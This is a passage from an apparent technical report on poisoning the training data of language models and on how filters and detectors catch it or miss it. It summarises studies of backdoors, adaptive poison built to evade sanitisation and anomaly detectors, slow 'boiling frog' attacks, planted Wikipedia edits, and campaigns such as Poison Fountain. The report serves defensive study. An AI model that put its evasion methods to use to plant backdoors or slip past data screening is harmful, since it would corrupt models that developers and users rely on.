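| Clustering of internal representations | The numbers a trained model computes for each example | Poison forms its own group inside the model |
| Influence and gradient tests | How each example would change the model | Poison changes the model in an unusual way |
| Language-model judges | Whether another model finds the example suspicious | A careful reader could see something wrong |

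Perplexity tests work well on random characters, which a language model predicts badly. But fluent poison can be easier to predict than clean data. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a perplexity filter, set to flag at most 5% of clean examples, on poisoned training examples for three benchmark tasks. It caught 2.8% of the poison in one task and none in the other two. In the tweet sentiment task, the median perplexity was 59 for poisoned examples and 233 for clean ones.

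The same paper also ranked examples by loss, the model's error on each one, after two rounds of training on the poisoned data. Nearly every poisoned example had a lower loss than the clean ones, so removing the examples with the lowest loss would have caught almost all the poison. But defenders normally remove those with the highest loss, and they cannot know in advance which end of the ranking to remove.

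Word counts work well for finding an invented trigger word. When Draganov and colleagues compared word frequencies in a suspect dataset with those in a reference dataset, they caught every example of a known backdoor with such a trigger and flagged no clean ones. The method caught no examples of another known attack, built around Israeli dishes, even after they tuned it to that attack.

Clustering methods rely on internal representations, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes from an input on the way to its answer. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) reported that backdoors leave a trace in them. To find it, a defender trains a model on the suspect data and takes all the examples with one label. For each example x, the defender computes

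score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

where R(x) is the example's representation, R̄ is the average for that label, and v is the direction in which the representations vary most. Poisoned examples tend to have high scores, so the defender removes the highest-scoring examples and trains again. In the 2018 experiments this often removed all the poison, and the error rate on images with the trigger fell to within 1% of a clean model's. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models of computer code.

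Later attacks avoided leaving this trace. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on sets of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The researchers restricted the search to the right category and allowed 135 images to be flagged, but in most tests the method found no poison. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) confirmed that poison from a range of existing attacks forms a separate group, then introduced attacks that avoid this separation. In its original form, the method also needs labelled categories, which web text lacks.

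Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if one training example were added or removed, without retraining the model. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) uses them to find the examples that make a model toxic. The defender must start from a behaviour they have already seen, which is a problem when nobody knows the trigger. *Under the Influence* (2026) warns that an example may get a misleadingly high score because it shares some other feature with the behaviour under study. For example, a search for the source of a model's praise for one car might return both favourable and unfavourable car reviews.

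A language model's accuracy as a judge depends heavily on how the defender uses it. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) used a judge with 14 billion parameters to check answers that several computers exchanged while training a model together. For one type of attack, the judge missed almost 86% of the poisoned answers when it gave only a verdict, but 3.75% when it reasoned step by step first. This reasoning takes more computing for every document, which adds up over a large corpus.

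### One filter step by step

A gradient test shows how such a filter turns an assumption into a decision. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, describe one for fine-tuning data. A gradient records how training on an example would change a model's parameters. Their assumption is that a clean example mostly strengthens what the model already does, so its gradient points in a few main directions. A poisoned example also has to connect a trigger to a response, which spreads its gradient over more directions. The filter works as follows:

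1. For each example, compute the gradient of the model's last layer, which scores every possible next token. Keep one-eighth of the rows and one-eighth of the columns to save time.
2. Split this matrix into separate directions and take the 16 strongest. Their strengths are σ₁ to σ₁₆.
3. Convert each strength to a share of the total, pⱼ = σⱼ / (σ₁ + … + σ₁₆).
4. Calculate how evenly the shares are spread, H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16.
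5. Plot the H values of all the examples. If there are two peaks, put the cut-off at the lowest point between them. Otherwise use 0.7.
6. Discard every example above the cut-off and train on the rest.

H is 0 if one direction holds all the strength, 0.25 if two directions share it equally, and 1 if all 16 do.

The researchers tested the filter on a model with 7 billion parameters, using four question-answering datasets and four known attacks, with 10% of the data poisoned. Without a defence, the attacks worked on 50% to 99.5% of prompts. The filter caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack, and none of the attacks worked afterwards.

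It also removed a good deal of clean data. Filter studies often report an F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that really are poisoned:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On WebQA, one of the datasets, F1 was about 70%. With perfect recall, that means nearly half the flagged examples were clean and the filter discarded 8% to 10% of all the clean data (this report's calculation).

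These attacks were also easy to detect, because every poisoned answer ended with the same invitation to click a malicious link. The filter worked when 1% to 90% of the data was poisoned, but 250 documents in a web-sized corpus would be too few to form a second peak, so detection would depend entirely on the default cut-off.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose that a corpus of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and that a filter catches all of them with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It would flag

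- 250 poisoned documents
- 0.001 × 999,999,750 ≈ 1,000,000 clean documents

Only about one in 4,000 flagged documents would be poisoned. At a minute per document, one person would need nearly 17,000 hours to read them all, or about eight years of full-time work. For half the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false-positive rate would need to be one in four million. These are this report's own calculations.

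Most of these filters also have false-positive rates above 0.1%. On clean data, Draganov and colleagues measured rates of 3.6% for their word-frequency filter and 7.8% for a language-model judge. At 5%, a filter would discard 50 million clean documents from the same corpus.

Filters that look for unusual examples would also remove more from rare dialects and obscure subjects than from common ones. The builder also can't learn much about whether an attack took place from the number of documents flagged. If a filter flags a million documents in a corpus with 250 poisoned ones, it will flag almost exactly as many in a corpus with none.

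### A test on crowdsourced maths questions

Small fine-tuning datasets should be much easier to filter, because an attacker's contributions make up a larger share of them. Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested this in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* on 5,040 clean maths examples and 100 poisoned ones. About 2% of the examples were poisoned, nearly 80,000 times the share in the calculation above.

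The attack was meant to make the finished model reveal questions that other people had contributed. The poison taught the model to produce a maths question when asked for a question on some topic. Each example looks harmless on its own, but the poison let the attacker recover 8.4% of other contributors' questions almost word for word from one 14-billion-parameter model, up from 2.4%.

The researchers tried three programs that detect unusual text, applying each to the instructions alone, the responses alone, and both together. They set each program to flag about 2% of examples, the true share of poison. They also asked a language model to judge each example for relevance, safety, privacy and similar qualities. Five of these ten tests found no poison. A detector called CVDD did best when applied to the responses. It caught 38.8% of the poison, and 36.9% of the examples it flagged were poisoned,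 for an F1 of 0.378.

One detector caught 40% of the poison, but only 2% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, no better than picking examples at random. The judge caught only 4% of the poison, and 1.7% of the examples it flagged were poisoned.

The attack's requests for questions all followed one template. A test for unusual text can miss such requests because they resemble one another. Counting repeated phrases might have exposed them, but Furukawa and Oprea did not test this.

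### TraceGuard and attackers who know about it

A filter called TraceGuard looks for such resemblances. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, reason that a few poisoned examples can change a model only if they reinforce one another, so they should have something in common that the attacker can't remove without weakening the attack. The filter is for images paired with text. It uses public models to measure six features of each pair, so the defender doesn't have to train on the suspect data first:

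- whether pairs with similar images also have similar captions
- whether pairs with similar captions also have similar images
- whether looking for related pairs by image and then by caption leads to different places than the reverse order
- how far similarity drops between a pair's neighbours in one medium and the same neighbours in the other
- how common the caption's most frequent phrase is in the whole dataset
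- whether deleting a phrase makes the caption fit similar images better

The filter combines these features into five rankings and counts how many of the rankings place each pair in the top 10%. It then looks for a cut-off that separates pairs with high counts from the rest, and adjusts the selection using phrases that the suspicious pairs share.

Across 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard caught an average of 98.4% of the poison and removed 5.4% of the clean data. The next-best filter caught 46.9% and removed 23.0%. In 13 of the 19 set-ups, attacks on models trained on data filtered by TraceGuard succeeded at most 1% of the time.

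However, catching most of the poison does not always stop an attack. TraceGuard caught 91% of the poison in the ToxicTextCLIP attack, but removing only those poisoned pairs reduced the attack's success rate from 81.2% to 79.0%, compared with 1.6% when the researchers removed all the poison.

The researchers also tested attackers who knew exactly how TraceGuard works. These attackers varied the wording of the poisoned captions, altered the images slightly, or did both. The table gives averages over three training runs.

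| Attack | What the attacker changed | Poison caught | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++ | Nothing | 100% | 87.4% | 4.2% |
| BadCLIP++ | Captions (eight wordings) | 100% | 87.2% | 9.0% |
| BadCLIP++ | Images and captions (four wordings) | 1% | 8.1% | 10.2% |
| MP-Nav | Nothing | 100% | 94.3% | 0.7% |
| MP-Nav | Captions (eight wordings) | 100% | 95.1% | 0.7% |
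| MP-Nav | Images | 75% | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | Nothing | 100% | 26.5% | 1.6% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | Captions (two wordings) | 12.7% | 33.9% | 16.5% |

The first two attacks support the idea behind the filter, because changes that hid the poison also ruined the attack. The third attack does not support it, because using two wordings instead of one hid most of the poison and the attack still seemed to work as well as before, though its success varied widely between runs.

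TraceGuard can also miss small amounts of poison. When Li and colleagues varied the share of poison in the BadCLIP++ attack, TraceGuard caught none of it at the four shares they tested below 5%, but still removed 10% of the data. In the main test, however, it caught all the poison from the same attack at a share of about 0.3% (this report's calculation). Its success may therefore depend on which clean examples surround the poison. On datasets with no poison, it removed 5% to 10% of the data, and 20% when the data came from several sources.

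### When the defender knows the attack

In most of these tests, the defender didn't know the attacker's goal. Draganov and colleagues gave some of their defences this information. In their attack, Phantom Transfer, one model writes the answers in a fine-tuning dataset and another model learns from them. They told the first model to be brief and to love one of four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. It then answered the 52,000 instructions in Alpaca, a public dataset. The researchers deleted every answer that matched one of about 100 patterns for the target, or that a judge linked to it in any of three readings.

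The remaining answers look like ordinary short answers, such as a three-word definition of a technical term. But when the researchers asked a model trained on them for its favourite religion, leader or country, it often named the target. Models trained on clean data almost never did.

The researchers first confirmed that their filters worked on several known attacks. A judge given the details of those attacks caught every poisoned example. On Phantom Transfer, no word-frequency filter or judge caught more than 6% of the poison, even when the judge was given the target, the method and the model that had written the answers. The same filters flag clean data by mistake at about that rate.

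The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini, one of the models they trained, named the target after each defence.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10%, for comparison | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequencies, tuned to the attack | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Judge that knew the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Rewriting every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
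| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Classifier trained on the same poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Rewriting helped considerably with three of the four targets but stopped none of the attacks. Only the classifier stopped an attack completely, the one using the Stalin data. It failed against the other three, even though the researchers had trained it on samples of the poison, which a real defender would not have.

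This was a fine-tuning experiment, and in the main tests the attacker supplied every answer in the dataset. When the researchers mixed in clean data, the attack's strength depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number: 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for simple backdoors. A stranger who can plant a few hundred pages in an open crawl would control a far smaller share of the data than the attacker did here, so the result matters more to developers who fine-tune on datasets made by someone else.

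### Poison designed to pass

The difficulty is older than language models. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied simple classifiers, including one that detects spam and one that sorts film reviews into good and bad. They tried five ways to discard suspicious training examples before training:

- distance from the average example with the same label
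- distance from that average along the line between the two labels' averages
- high loss in a model trained on all the data
- features outside the main patterns of variation in the data
- distance from the five nearest examples

These five defences stopped all the existing attacks the researchers tried, which others had designed without defences in mind. The researchers then designed attacks to evade all five. With 3% of the data poisoned, the new attacks raised the spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24% and the review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

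The attacks work because the defender learns what is normal from data that already contains the poison. If the attacker places several poisoned examples close together, each has near neighbours, so none looks isolated. A few examples can hardly shift a test based on averages, so the attacker calculates where its cut-off will be and keeps the poisoned examples inside it.

Koh and colleagues assumed the attacker knew a great deal, including the clean data and the training procedure, and the poison could still have looked odd to a person. Bunching poisoned examples together is also riskier for the attacker in a text corpus, where deduplication removes near-copies. But their main point applies to any filter: success against attacks that ignore it is weak evidence that it will stop attacks designed to evade it.

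An attacker can also leave the intended behaviour out of the corpus entirely. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, call this indirect poisoning. They wanted dataset owners to be able to prove that someone had trained a model on their data, so they tried to teach models secret responses to secret prompts that appear nowhere in the corpus. They searched for other text whose effect on the model would be as close as possible to that of the secret itself, by maximising

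cos(g_secret, g_poison)

where each g is a gradient and the cosine is 1 when both point in the same direction.

Researchers trained models with up to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, poisoning less than 0.005% of the tokens to teach the models secret responses to secret prompts. The largest model ranked the tokens of the secret responses among its likeliest predictions so often that the odds of this happening in an unpoisoned model were below 1 in 10⁵⁵. Scores on standard benchmarks did not change noticeably. Searching the corpus for the secret prompts or responses would have found nothing, because neither appeared in it.

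However, the text they planted was a jumble of unrelated words. An ordinary quality classifier rated all of it as low quality, so the filters described in the previous section would probably have removed it. The attacker must also know which tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) the model uses, and must train their own model to design the poison. Bouaziz and colleagues expect that further work could make the text harder to detect.

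Readable poison can also work without examples of the behaviour it causes. In Hu and colleagues' agent experiments, the planted documents presented the link between the trigger and the malicious command as fact, and the agent later acted on it. A filter that looks for recordings of an agent misbehaving would miss these documents.

### Whether poison can always be told from clean data

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no filter can detect backdoors in general. They reason that a backdoor trigger is one of the features an image classifier learns to associate with labels, and that a rare natural feature can have exactly the same effect.

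To show this, they added hats to some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection, and left the labels alone. The pictures were still plausible photographs of cats. But when the researchers added a hat to a picture of something else, the trained model tended to classify it as a cat. They also found that the original ImageNet data, in which nobody had planted anything, had already created a similar weakness. Adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a model classify the picture as "tennis ball".

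It is hard to say why a filter should remove the hats but keep the tennis balls. The only difference is that someone added the hats on purpose, and the data doesn't record that. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence must assume something about clean data or the attack, and fails when an attacker violates that assumption.

The same reasoning applies even more strongly to belief manipulation. A satisfied driver and someone running a campaign could write identical comments praising Citroën. No test of one such comment can tell which of them wrote it, but a test that compares many comments might still find the campaign.

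Some defences don't need to identify the poison. One combines many models to guarantee that the final answer won't change if an attacker has altered no more than a fixed number of examples. But this works only if the model can do without features that appear in few examples, and many useful features are rare. Khaddaj and colleagues say such guarantees can therefore cover only a limited number of poisoned examples if the model is to stay accurate.

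They also propose an assumption that they think is harder to violate, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a certain feature when k training examples contain it. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or the effect of adding one more such example. An attacker who can plant only a few examples needs each of them to have a large effect. If some natural feature is even stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's own, so a defender has reason to deal with it first. The researchers used this idea to detect several standard attacks on image classifiers. To illustrate it, they trained 100,000 small models on random halves of one dataset, which nobody could do with large language models, though their detection method uses a cheaper approximation.

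The argument also does not show that every actual attack is hard to detect. In many of the tests above, filters caught all the poison when the attack used an invented word, a fixed phrase or another known pattern. Hiding the poison can also weaken the attack, as it did in two of the three attacks adapted to TraceGuard. Filters for known attacks are therefore worth running, because they stop anyone who copies a published method unchanged.

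Hiding a trigger does not always make it less effective, though. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, an ordinary-looking file path was a far more effective trigger than a rare string of characters. They recommend screening data for poison, but they consider monitoring the finished agent's behavior more practical because nobody can guarantee a clean corpus.

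## Why patience defeats each check

The checks described so far look for changed files, unusual-looking documents, or edits that moderators will soon undo. A patient attacker avoids all three by planting ordinary-looking material before anyone collects it, leaving it in place and spreading it over many pages. This takes money and effort, and the attacker risks discovery without knowing what developers will collect. Real campaigns have got text into public crawls and at least one published training corpus, but there is no evidence so far that they changed a trained model.

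### What each check misses

Hash checks and signed provenance records both accept a file that was already poisoned when the curator or crawler first collected it.

Hashes do make the attacker's job harder, because they force the attacker to buy domains before the data is collected. At that point there is no published index of lapsed domains and captions to choose from, so the attacker must guess which sites the curator will include. They must also keep renewing each domain, since nobody can download the poisoned file once the site is gone.

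Copying pages in random order helps only if the poison is online for less time than the copying takes. No moderator can remove text from a page the attacker owns, so the poison can stay online throughout the copying, and the order makes no difference.

Delaying a snapshot gives reviewers time to undo edits, but only those they recognise as malicious. Carlini and colleagues warn that an attacker might make a series of changes that look valid to people and affect only what a machine learns. Suppose that reviewers would recognise a share q of malicious edits if they had unlimited time, and that they undo a share F(T) of those within the waiting period. The share of malicious edits that gets through is

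1 − q × F(T)

On English Wikipedia, about 90% of the edits that are eventually reverted are reverted within a day, but nobody knows what share of malicious edits is ever reverted. If half were, at the same speed, a one-day wait would let through 55% of malicious edits, and waiting forever would still let through 50% (this report's illustration).

Comparing a page with its older copies won't reveal poison that was already there when the crawler first visited. Holding new text back until a second crawl only delays poison that is still online at that crawl.

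Slow changes are also hard to catch if the builder flags only pages that differ a lot from their previous copy. An attacker who replaces 5% of a page's original text each month will have replaced all of it after 20 months, although each copy is nearly the same as the one before. A builder can catch this by also comparing the newest copy with the oldest. But honest sites rewrite their pages over the years too, so this comparison would flag many of them.

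Filters score documents one at a time, but a poisoning attack depends on the combined effect of many documents. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran poisoned documents from three published attacks, along with the clean version of each, through individual filters and public cleaning pipelines. The pass rates for poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some tests the poisoned versions passed more often.

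Looking for patterns across documents works better, but an attacker can weaken this check by spreading the poison over time. If an attacker gets 250 documents into a corpus over five years of monthly crawls, each crawl contains about four of them. A builder who searches each crawl separately is unlikely to find a pattern in four documents among some two billion. The merged corpus contains all 250, so a builder should repeat the search there.

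### A sum for repeated edits

An attacker whose edits are easy to recognise can still succeed by making enough of them. Suppose that Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, and that each malicious edit stayed up for the 2.5 hours that Carlini and colleagues give as the average review time. The snapshot would capture an edit with probability 2.5/24. To get 250 captures, this report's planning figure, the attacker would need an expected

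250 ÷ (2.5/24) = 2,400 edits

If the edits succeed or fail independently, about 2,700 would give the attacker a 98% chance of at least 250 captures. Under random order, an attacker therefore needs about ten times as many edits as one who can time every edit perfectly. These calculations, like the others in this part, are the report's own.

An attacker making 2,400 edits in a single day would average 100 an hour, which Wikipedia's rate limits and bans are meant to prevent. Spread over two years of monthly snapshots, the same total would be only 100 edits per snapshot, and each snapshot would capture about ten of them. Over five years, the attacker would need only 40 edits per snapshot, with about four captured.

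Spreading out the edits still leaves the attacker with problems. If moderators banned each account after five bad edits, the attacker would need 480 accounts. The calculation also assumes that moderators undo every edit within hours, so the campaign would leave 2,400 reversions in Wikipedia's public history. If most of them involved the same company or phrase, a search of that history would reveal the campaign. A corpus builder who applied later reversions to each snapshot would remove all 250 captures, even without noticing the pattern.

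The attacker would do better with edits that reviewers never recognise as malicious. A snapshot captures every edit still up when it copies the page, so 250 such edits would be enough. They would also appear in later snapshots until someone removed them.

### When captures accumulate

Getting poisoned edits captured in snapshots over two years helps the attacker only if someone trains on all those snapshots together. Each Wikipedia snapshot contains the whole encyclopedia, so a developer who wants its text normally takes the newest one. In the two-year example, that snapshot contains about ten poisoned articles rather than 250. Models trained on an earlier snapshot keep whatever they learned from it, but that snapshot also contained only about ten.

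Web corpora are different because their builders merge many crawls. Dolma 3, for example, draws on 104 Common Crawl releases. But captures do not always accumulate, because builders also remove duplicates. The table shows what would happen to a planted comment that was online during one crawl and gone by the next.

| How the builder makes the corpus | What happens to the planted comment |
|---|---|
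| Uses only the newest snapshot | It disappears when the next snapshot comes out |
| Merges crawls and keeps the newest of several near-copies | A later clean copy usually replaces it, if the crawler returned to the page |
| Merges crawls but removes duplicates only within each one | It stays in the corpus |

Dolma 3 keeps the newest near-copy of a page, so it can replace a clean page with a poisoned one, but it can also undo a short-lived attack. Whoever controls the page at the last crawl has the advantage. A patient attacker who leaves the comment up keeps that advantage, but one whose comments moderators soon delete loses many of the gains from earlier crawls.

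### Teaching a detector to accept the attack

A patient attacker can also weaken the detector itself if its operator keeps retraining it on recent data. Researchers demonstrated this on network traffic well before large language models existed. They called the method the boiling frog, after the folk tale about a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating up.

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack on a detector that watches an internet provider's main network for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with traffic. The researchers used traffic data recorded every five minutes on 54 links in Abilene, a network with 12 hubs. A longer paper, *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), developed the attack and a defence against it.

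The detector works as follows:

1. It takes a week of measurements and finds the four main patterns in how traffic varies across the links. The method is called principal component analysis, or PCA.
2. It splits each new measurement y into a part that fits those patterns and a remainder, y = y_normal + y_rest.
3. It raises an alarm if the squared size of y_rest is above a threshold.
4. After a week, the operator removes the measurements that raised an alarm and trains the detector again on what is left.

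The attacker controls one hub and plans to flood a particular route. They first add junk traffic to that route, which makes its volume vary more. The detector learns to treat large swings there as normal, so it may miss the later flood. In the boiling-frog version, the attacker starts with so little junk that the detector accepts most of it. Each retraining makes the detector more tolerant, so the attacker can add a little more the following week.

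| Junk traffic added before the attack | Chance that the detector misses the attack |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| 4% on average, for one week | About 8% |
| 10% on average, for one week | 24% |
| Growing by 5% a week, for three weeks | 50% |

Growth of 5% a week for three weeks comes to about 16% if it compounds (this report's calculation). Rubinstein and colleagues found that the slow method could make the detector miss as many attacks as the fast method did, with far less junk traffic. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a companion abstract, reports that the poisoning has to last only moderately longer.

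The same thing could happen to a text filter that learns what is normal from earlier crawls. Suppose a builder looks for phrases that are much more common in this year's crawl than in last year's. If a campaign has grown slowly for five years, last year's crawl already contains most of it, so the increase looks small. The builder could compare against a fixed collection from before the campaign began, but wouldn't know when that was, and an old collection would make new products and events look suspicious too.

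Rubinstein and colleagues proposed a different remedy, a detector also called Antidote. It finds the main patterns with a measure of spread based on medians, which a few extreme values hardly affect. They also changed how it sets the alarm threshold. Poisoning had little effect on this detector, and it performed about as well as the original when nobody was attacking. Some other detectors use autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reproduce normal data and so reproduce unusual data badly. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) reports that some of these also resist poisoning, even though they keep retraining.

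However, a median protects a detector only while most of the data is unpoisoned. Five thousand planted comments would barely affect a measure taken over the whole web, but an attacker could easily write most of the text online about a small company. Graf and colleagues make a similar point about languages with little online text, where an attacker could more easily supply a large share of it.

### Poison Fountain and the crawler traps

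The best-measured persistent campaign is Poison Fountain, a service that supplies faulty text and code for AI companies' crawlers to collect. It drew press attention in January 2026. The people behind it wrote on its website that they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", as quoted in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026). An anonymous source told *The Register* that they worked for major US AI companies.

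Participating website owners forward crawlers' requests to a central feed, which generates a new page each time. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses in August 2026, checked 322 of them by hand, and found invented facts, misused programming functions or faulty logic in 68% of those. The errors are hard to find automatically. Three human annotators agreed with one another almost perfectly, but none of the six language models the researchers tried came close to matching them.

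Ordinary cleaning did not check for these errors either. Zhang and colleagues ran the code through the cleaning pipeline for StarCoder2, a model that writes code, and 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. StarCoder2's builders took their code from public repositories rather than web pages, so someone would first have to upload the faulty code to one. The researchers also ran the prose through reproductions of the cleaning used for three corpora, and 50.8% passed for C4, 13.0% for FineWeb and 0.1% for DCLM. These differences came mostly from the text's formatting.

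Zhang and colleagues found only 14 captures of the feed's output in Common Crawl's six crawls from January to June 2026. At that rate, collecting 250 documents would take about nine years, even if cleaning removed none (this report's calculation). The true number of captures is probably higher, because the researchers could check only addresses disclosed on Reddit, and AI companies' own crawlers may have collected more.

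Poison Fountain is persistent, but it lacks the kind of patience that defeats every check. Its feed almost never serves the same text twice, so a developer who accepted new text only after a second crawl found it again would reject nearly all of it. The changing text is harder to remove later, because developers can't search a corpus for known copies and would have to look for the addresses that served it.

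Zhang and colleagues also traced the output of crawler tarpits, programs that trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Tarpits are mainly meant to waste a crawler's time, but their text can still end up in a corpus. The same six crawls contained 495 distinct documents from a maze run by the developer of the Nepenthes tarpit.

One page from that maze reached FineWeb, a published training corpus. The researchers found it by searching FineWeb's documents from two 2025 crawls, which had captured 36 of the maze's pages. The page's timestamp matched the Common Crawl capture to the second. One page in 36 is consistent with their own reproduction of FineWeb's cleaning, in which 3.0% of the maze's archived pages survived. At that survival rate and the maze's 2026 pace, getting 250 pages through would take more than eight years (this report's calculation).

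These results show that text planted on a permanent page can pass from the open web into a training corpus. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the text, so we can't tell from their results whether it would change one. The text was also not designed to install a particular backdoor or belief, so even 250 pages of it might have no noticeable effect.

### Fake news sites and hoaxes

Some websites may exist mainly to influence chatbots. The blog post *I have a theory about AI fake news site The Editorial* describes a site that mostly covers subjects such as Taiwan and Chinese involvement in Africa, from a viewpoint friendly to China. The site also publishes stories about journalism, which journalists are likely to share. The blogger suggests that the resulting links might make the site look trustworthy to the people or programs that select training data. The blogger admits this is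 speculation, and the post offers no evidence that any developer used the site.

Still, a site like this would pass most of the checks in this report. The owner controls every page, nothing needs to change after publication, and links from respected sites would be genuine. A network of such sites could also satisfy a consensus rule.

Some Wikipedia hoaxes have lasted for years despite human review because they were plausible and few people read them. A hoax that lasted five years would appear in 60 monthly snapshots, and neither random order nor a one-day delay would keep it out of any of them. Most hoaxes are probably jokes or tests of the encyclopedia, so their survival is evidence about reviewers rather than about attacks on models.

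### Live search is a different problem

Chatbots often search the web while answering a question, and they may repeat false claims from a page that was never in their training data. Press reports sometimes call this "poisoning" too, but the defences in this reference apply only to training.

*Poisoning AI Training Data*, a post on Schneier on Security, describes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing a championship that doesn't exist. Less than 24 hours later, Google's Gemini app and other leading chatbots were repeating the claim. Although the post's title refers to training data, the chatbots almost certainly found the page through search, because a day is far too short to collect a page, train a model on it and release the model.

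AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes another case, along with a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that discusses data poisoning. People spreading misinformation once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to falsely report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary is also built from pages found at the time of the search, so this doesn't show that anyone changed a model either.

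| Case | Evidence about training data | Evidence about live search |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 14 captures in Common Crawl | None in the study |
| Nepenthes maze | 495 documents in Common Crawl in early 2026, and one 2025 page in FineWeb | None in the study |
| The Editorial | None, only a blogger's theory | None |
| Hot-dog page | None | Chatbots repeated it within a day |
| False report of Trump's death | None | A search summary repeated it |

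To tell the two effects apart, an investigator can ask the chatbot the same question with search turned off. If the false claim disappears, it probably came from search. If it remains, the investigator still has to check that the claim was online before the model's training data ended and that the model didn't guess it from the wording of the question.

A page can mislead search users today and remain online until a crawler collects it for a future model. Misleading search users gives the owner a reason to keep the page up in the meantime, so waiting is less of a burden than it would be for an attacker interested only in training.

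### What patience costs the attacker

To maintain a long campaign, attackers have to renew domains, replace banned accounts, and update their generators as cleaning software changes. Poison Fountain's developer announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026. The same person wrote more than half of the posts in the project's Reddit group, so the campaign might not outlast that person's interest. Website owners can take part easily, but they depend on the central feed.

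The attacker also can't know what crawlers will collect. Zhang and colleagues checked eight disclosed addresses that were supposed to serve generated content, and Common Crawl had stored no such content from five of them. The reasons were mundane:

- one site blocked AI crawlers
- one built its pages in the visitor's browser, so the crawler stored them without their content
- one returned only messages telling the crawler to slow down
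- one served ordinary blog pages
- one, which forwarded requests to Poison Fountain, did not appear in Common Crawl at all

All three successful addresses belonged to the tools' developers. An attacker could check Common Crawl's public index to see which of their pages it had captured, but AI companies don't publish what their own crawlers collect.

Even if planted text gets into a corpus, it may not work on a model trained years later, because the attacker has to guess how the developer will extract, clean and rewrite it. Some attacks require more precise knowledge. The indirect poisoning that Bouaziz and colleagues tested, for example, works only if the attacker knows how the model splits text into tokens, which the developer may change between models.

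Adding more poison over the years may not help an attacker much either. In Graf and colleagues' test of planted brand preferences, a hundredfold increase in poison raised the shift in their largest model only from 11.2 to 19.0 percentage points. After later training on conversations, those shifts fell to 2.3 and 2.6 points, so an attacker who spent years adding the extra poison would have gained only 0.3 points in the finished model. This may not hold for backdoors, which can survive later training better than a mild preference.

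Longer campaigns are also more likely to be discovered. If a campaign has a 2% chance of discovery each month, it has only about a 30% chance of lasting five years unnoticed (this report's illustration). Campaigns that recruit volunteers are even easier to find. Zhang and colleagues located the successful addresses through public Reddit posts, and they suggest that developers use such disclosures to decide which sources to exclude. By August 2026, the movement had also reached the general technology press, in TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*. A lone attacker who tells nobody avoids the added risk of recruiting, but has to do all the work.

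A defender who finds one planted comment does less damage to the attack if nothing connects that comment to the others. But keeping the comments separate takes more work, and an attacker who reuses an account, a domain registration or a favourite phrase may lead the defender to the rest.

Time is the constraint an attacker can do least about. An attacker who needs more poisoned documents can often post more, but can't go back and post them earlier. For this reason, *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) proposes measuring an attack by how early it began and how long it lasted, instead of by how many documents it planted.

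## Using the dates of data to limit a long attack

A developer who knows when each training item appeared can train a separate model on each month's data and combine their predictions by vote. An attacker who started recently can then corrupt only the newest models, however many items they planted. Wang and Feizi proved that such a vote can protect a classifier against attacks that began within the most recent half of the period the models cover, and against short attacks whenever they took place. But the proofs hold only if attackers can't forge the dates, which is hard to ensure on the open web, and the method does not transfer easily to large language models. Developers can instead hold new text back or train only on old text, but their models are then less current.

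### Measuring an attack by time

Wang and Feizi give every item a birth date, the time when it became available for collection. They count as poisoned both the items an attacker adds and the clean items an attacker removes, for example by blocking an upload. If t_first and t_last are the earliest and latest birth dates among these items, and t_end is when data collection ends, then

earliness = t_end − t_first + 1

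duration = t_last − t_first + 1

The extra 1 makes the count include both the first and last periods. Suppose a developer collects data until the end of December, and an attacker plants the first item in May and the last in July. The attack has an earliness of 12 − 5 + 1 = 8 months and a duration of 7 − 5 + 1 = 3 months.

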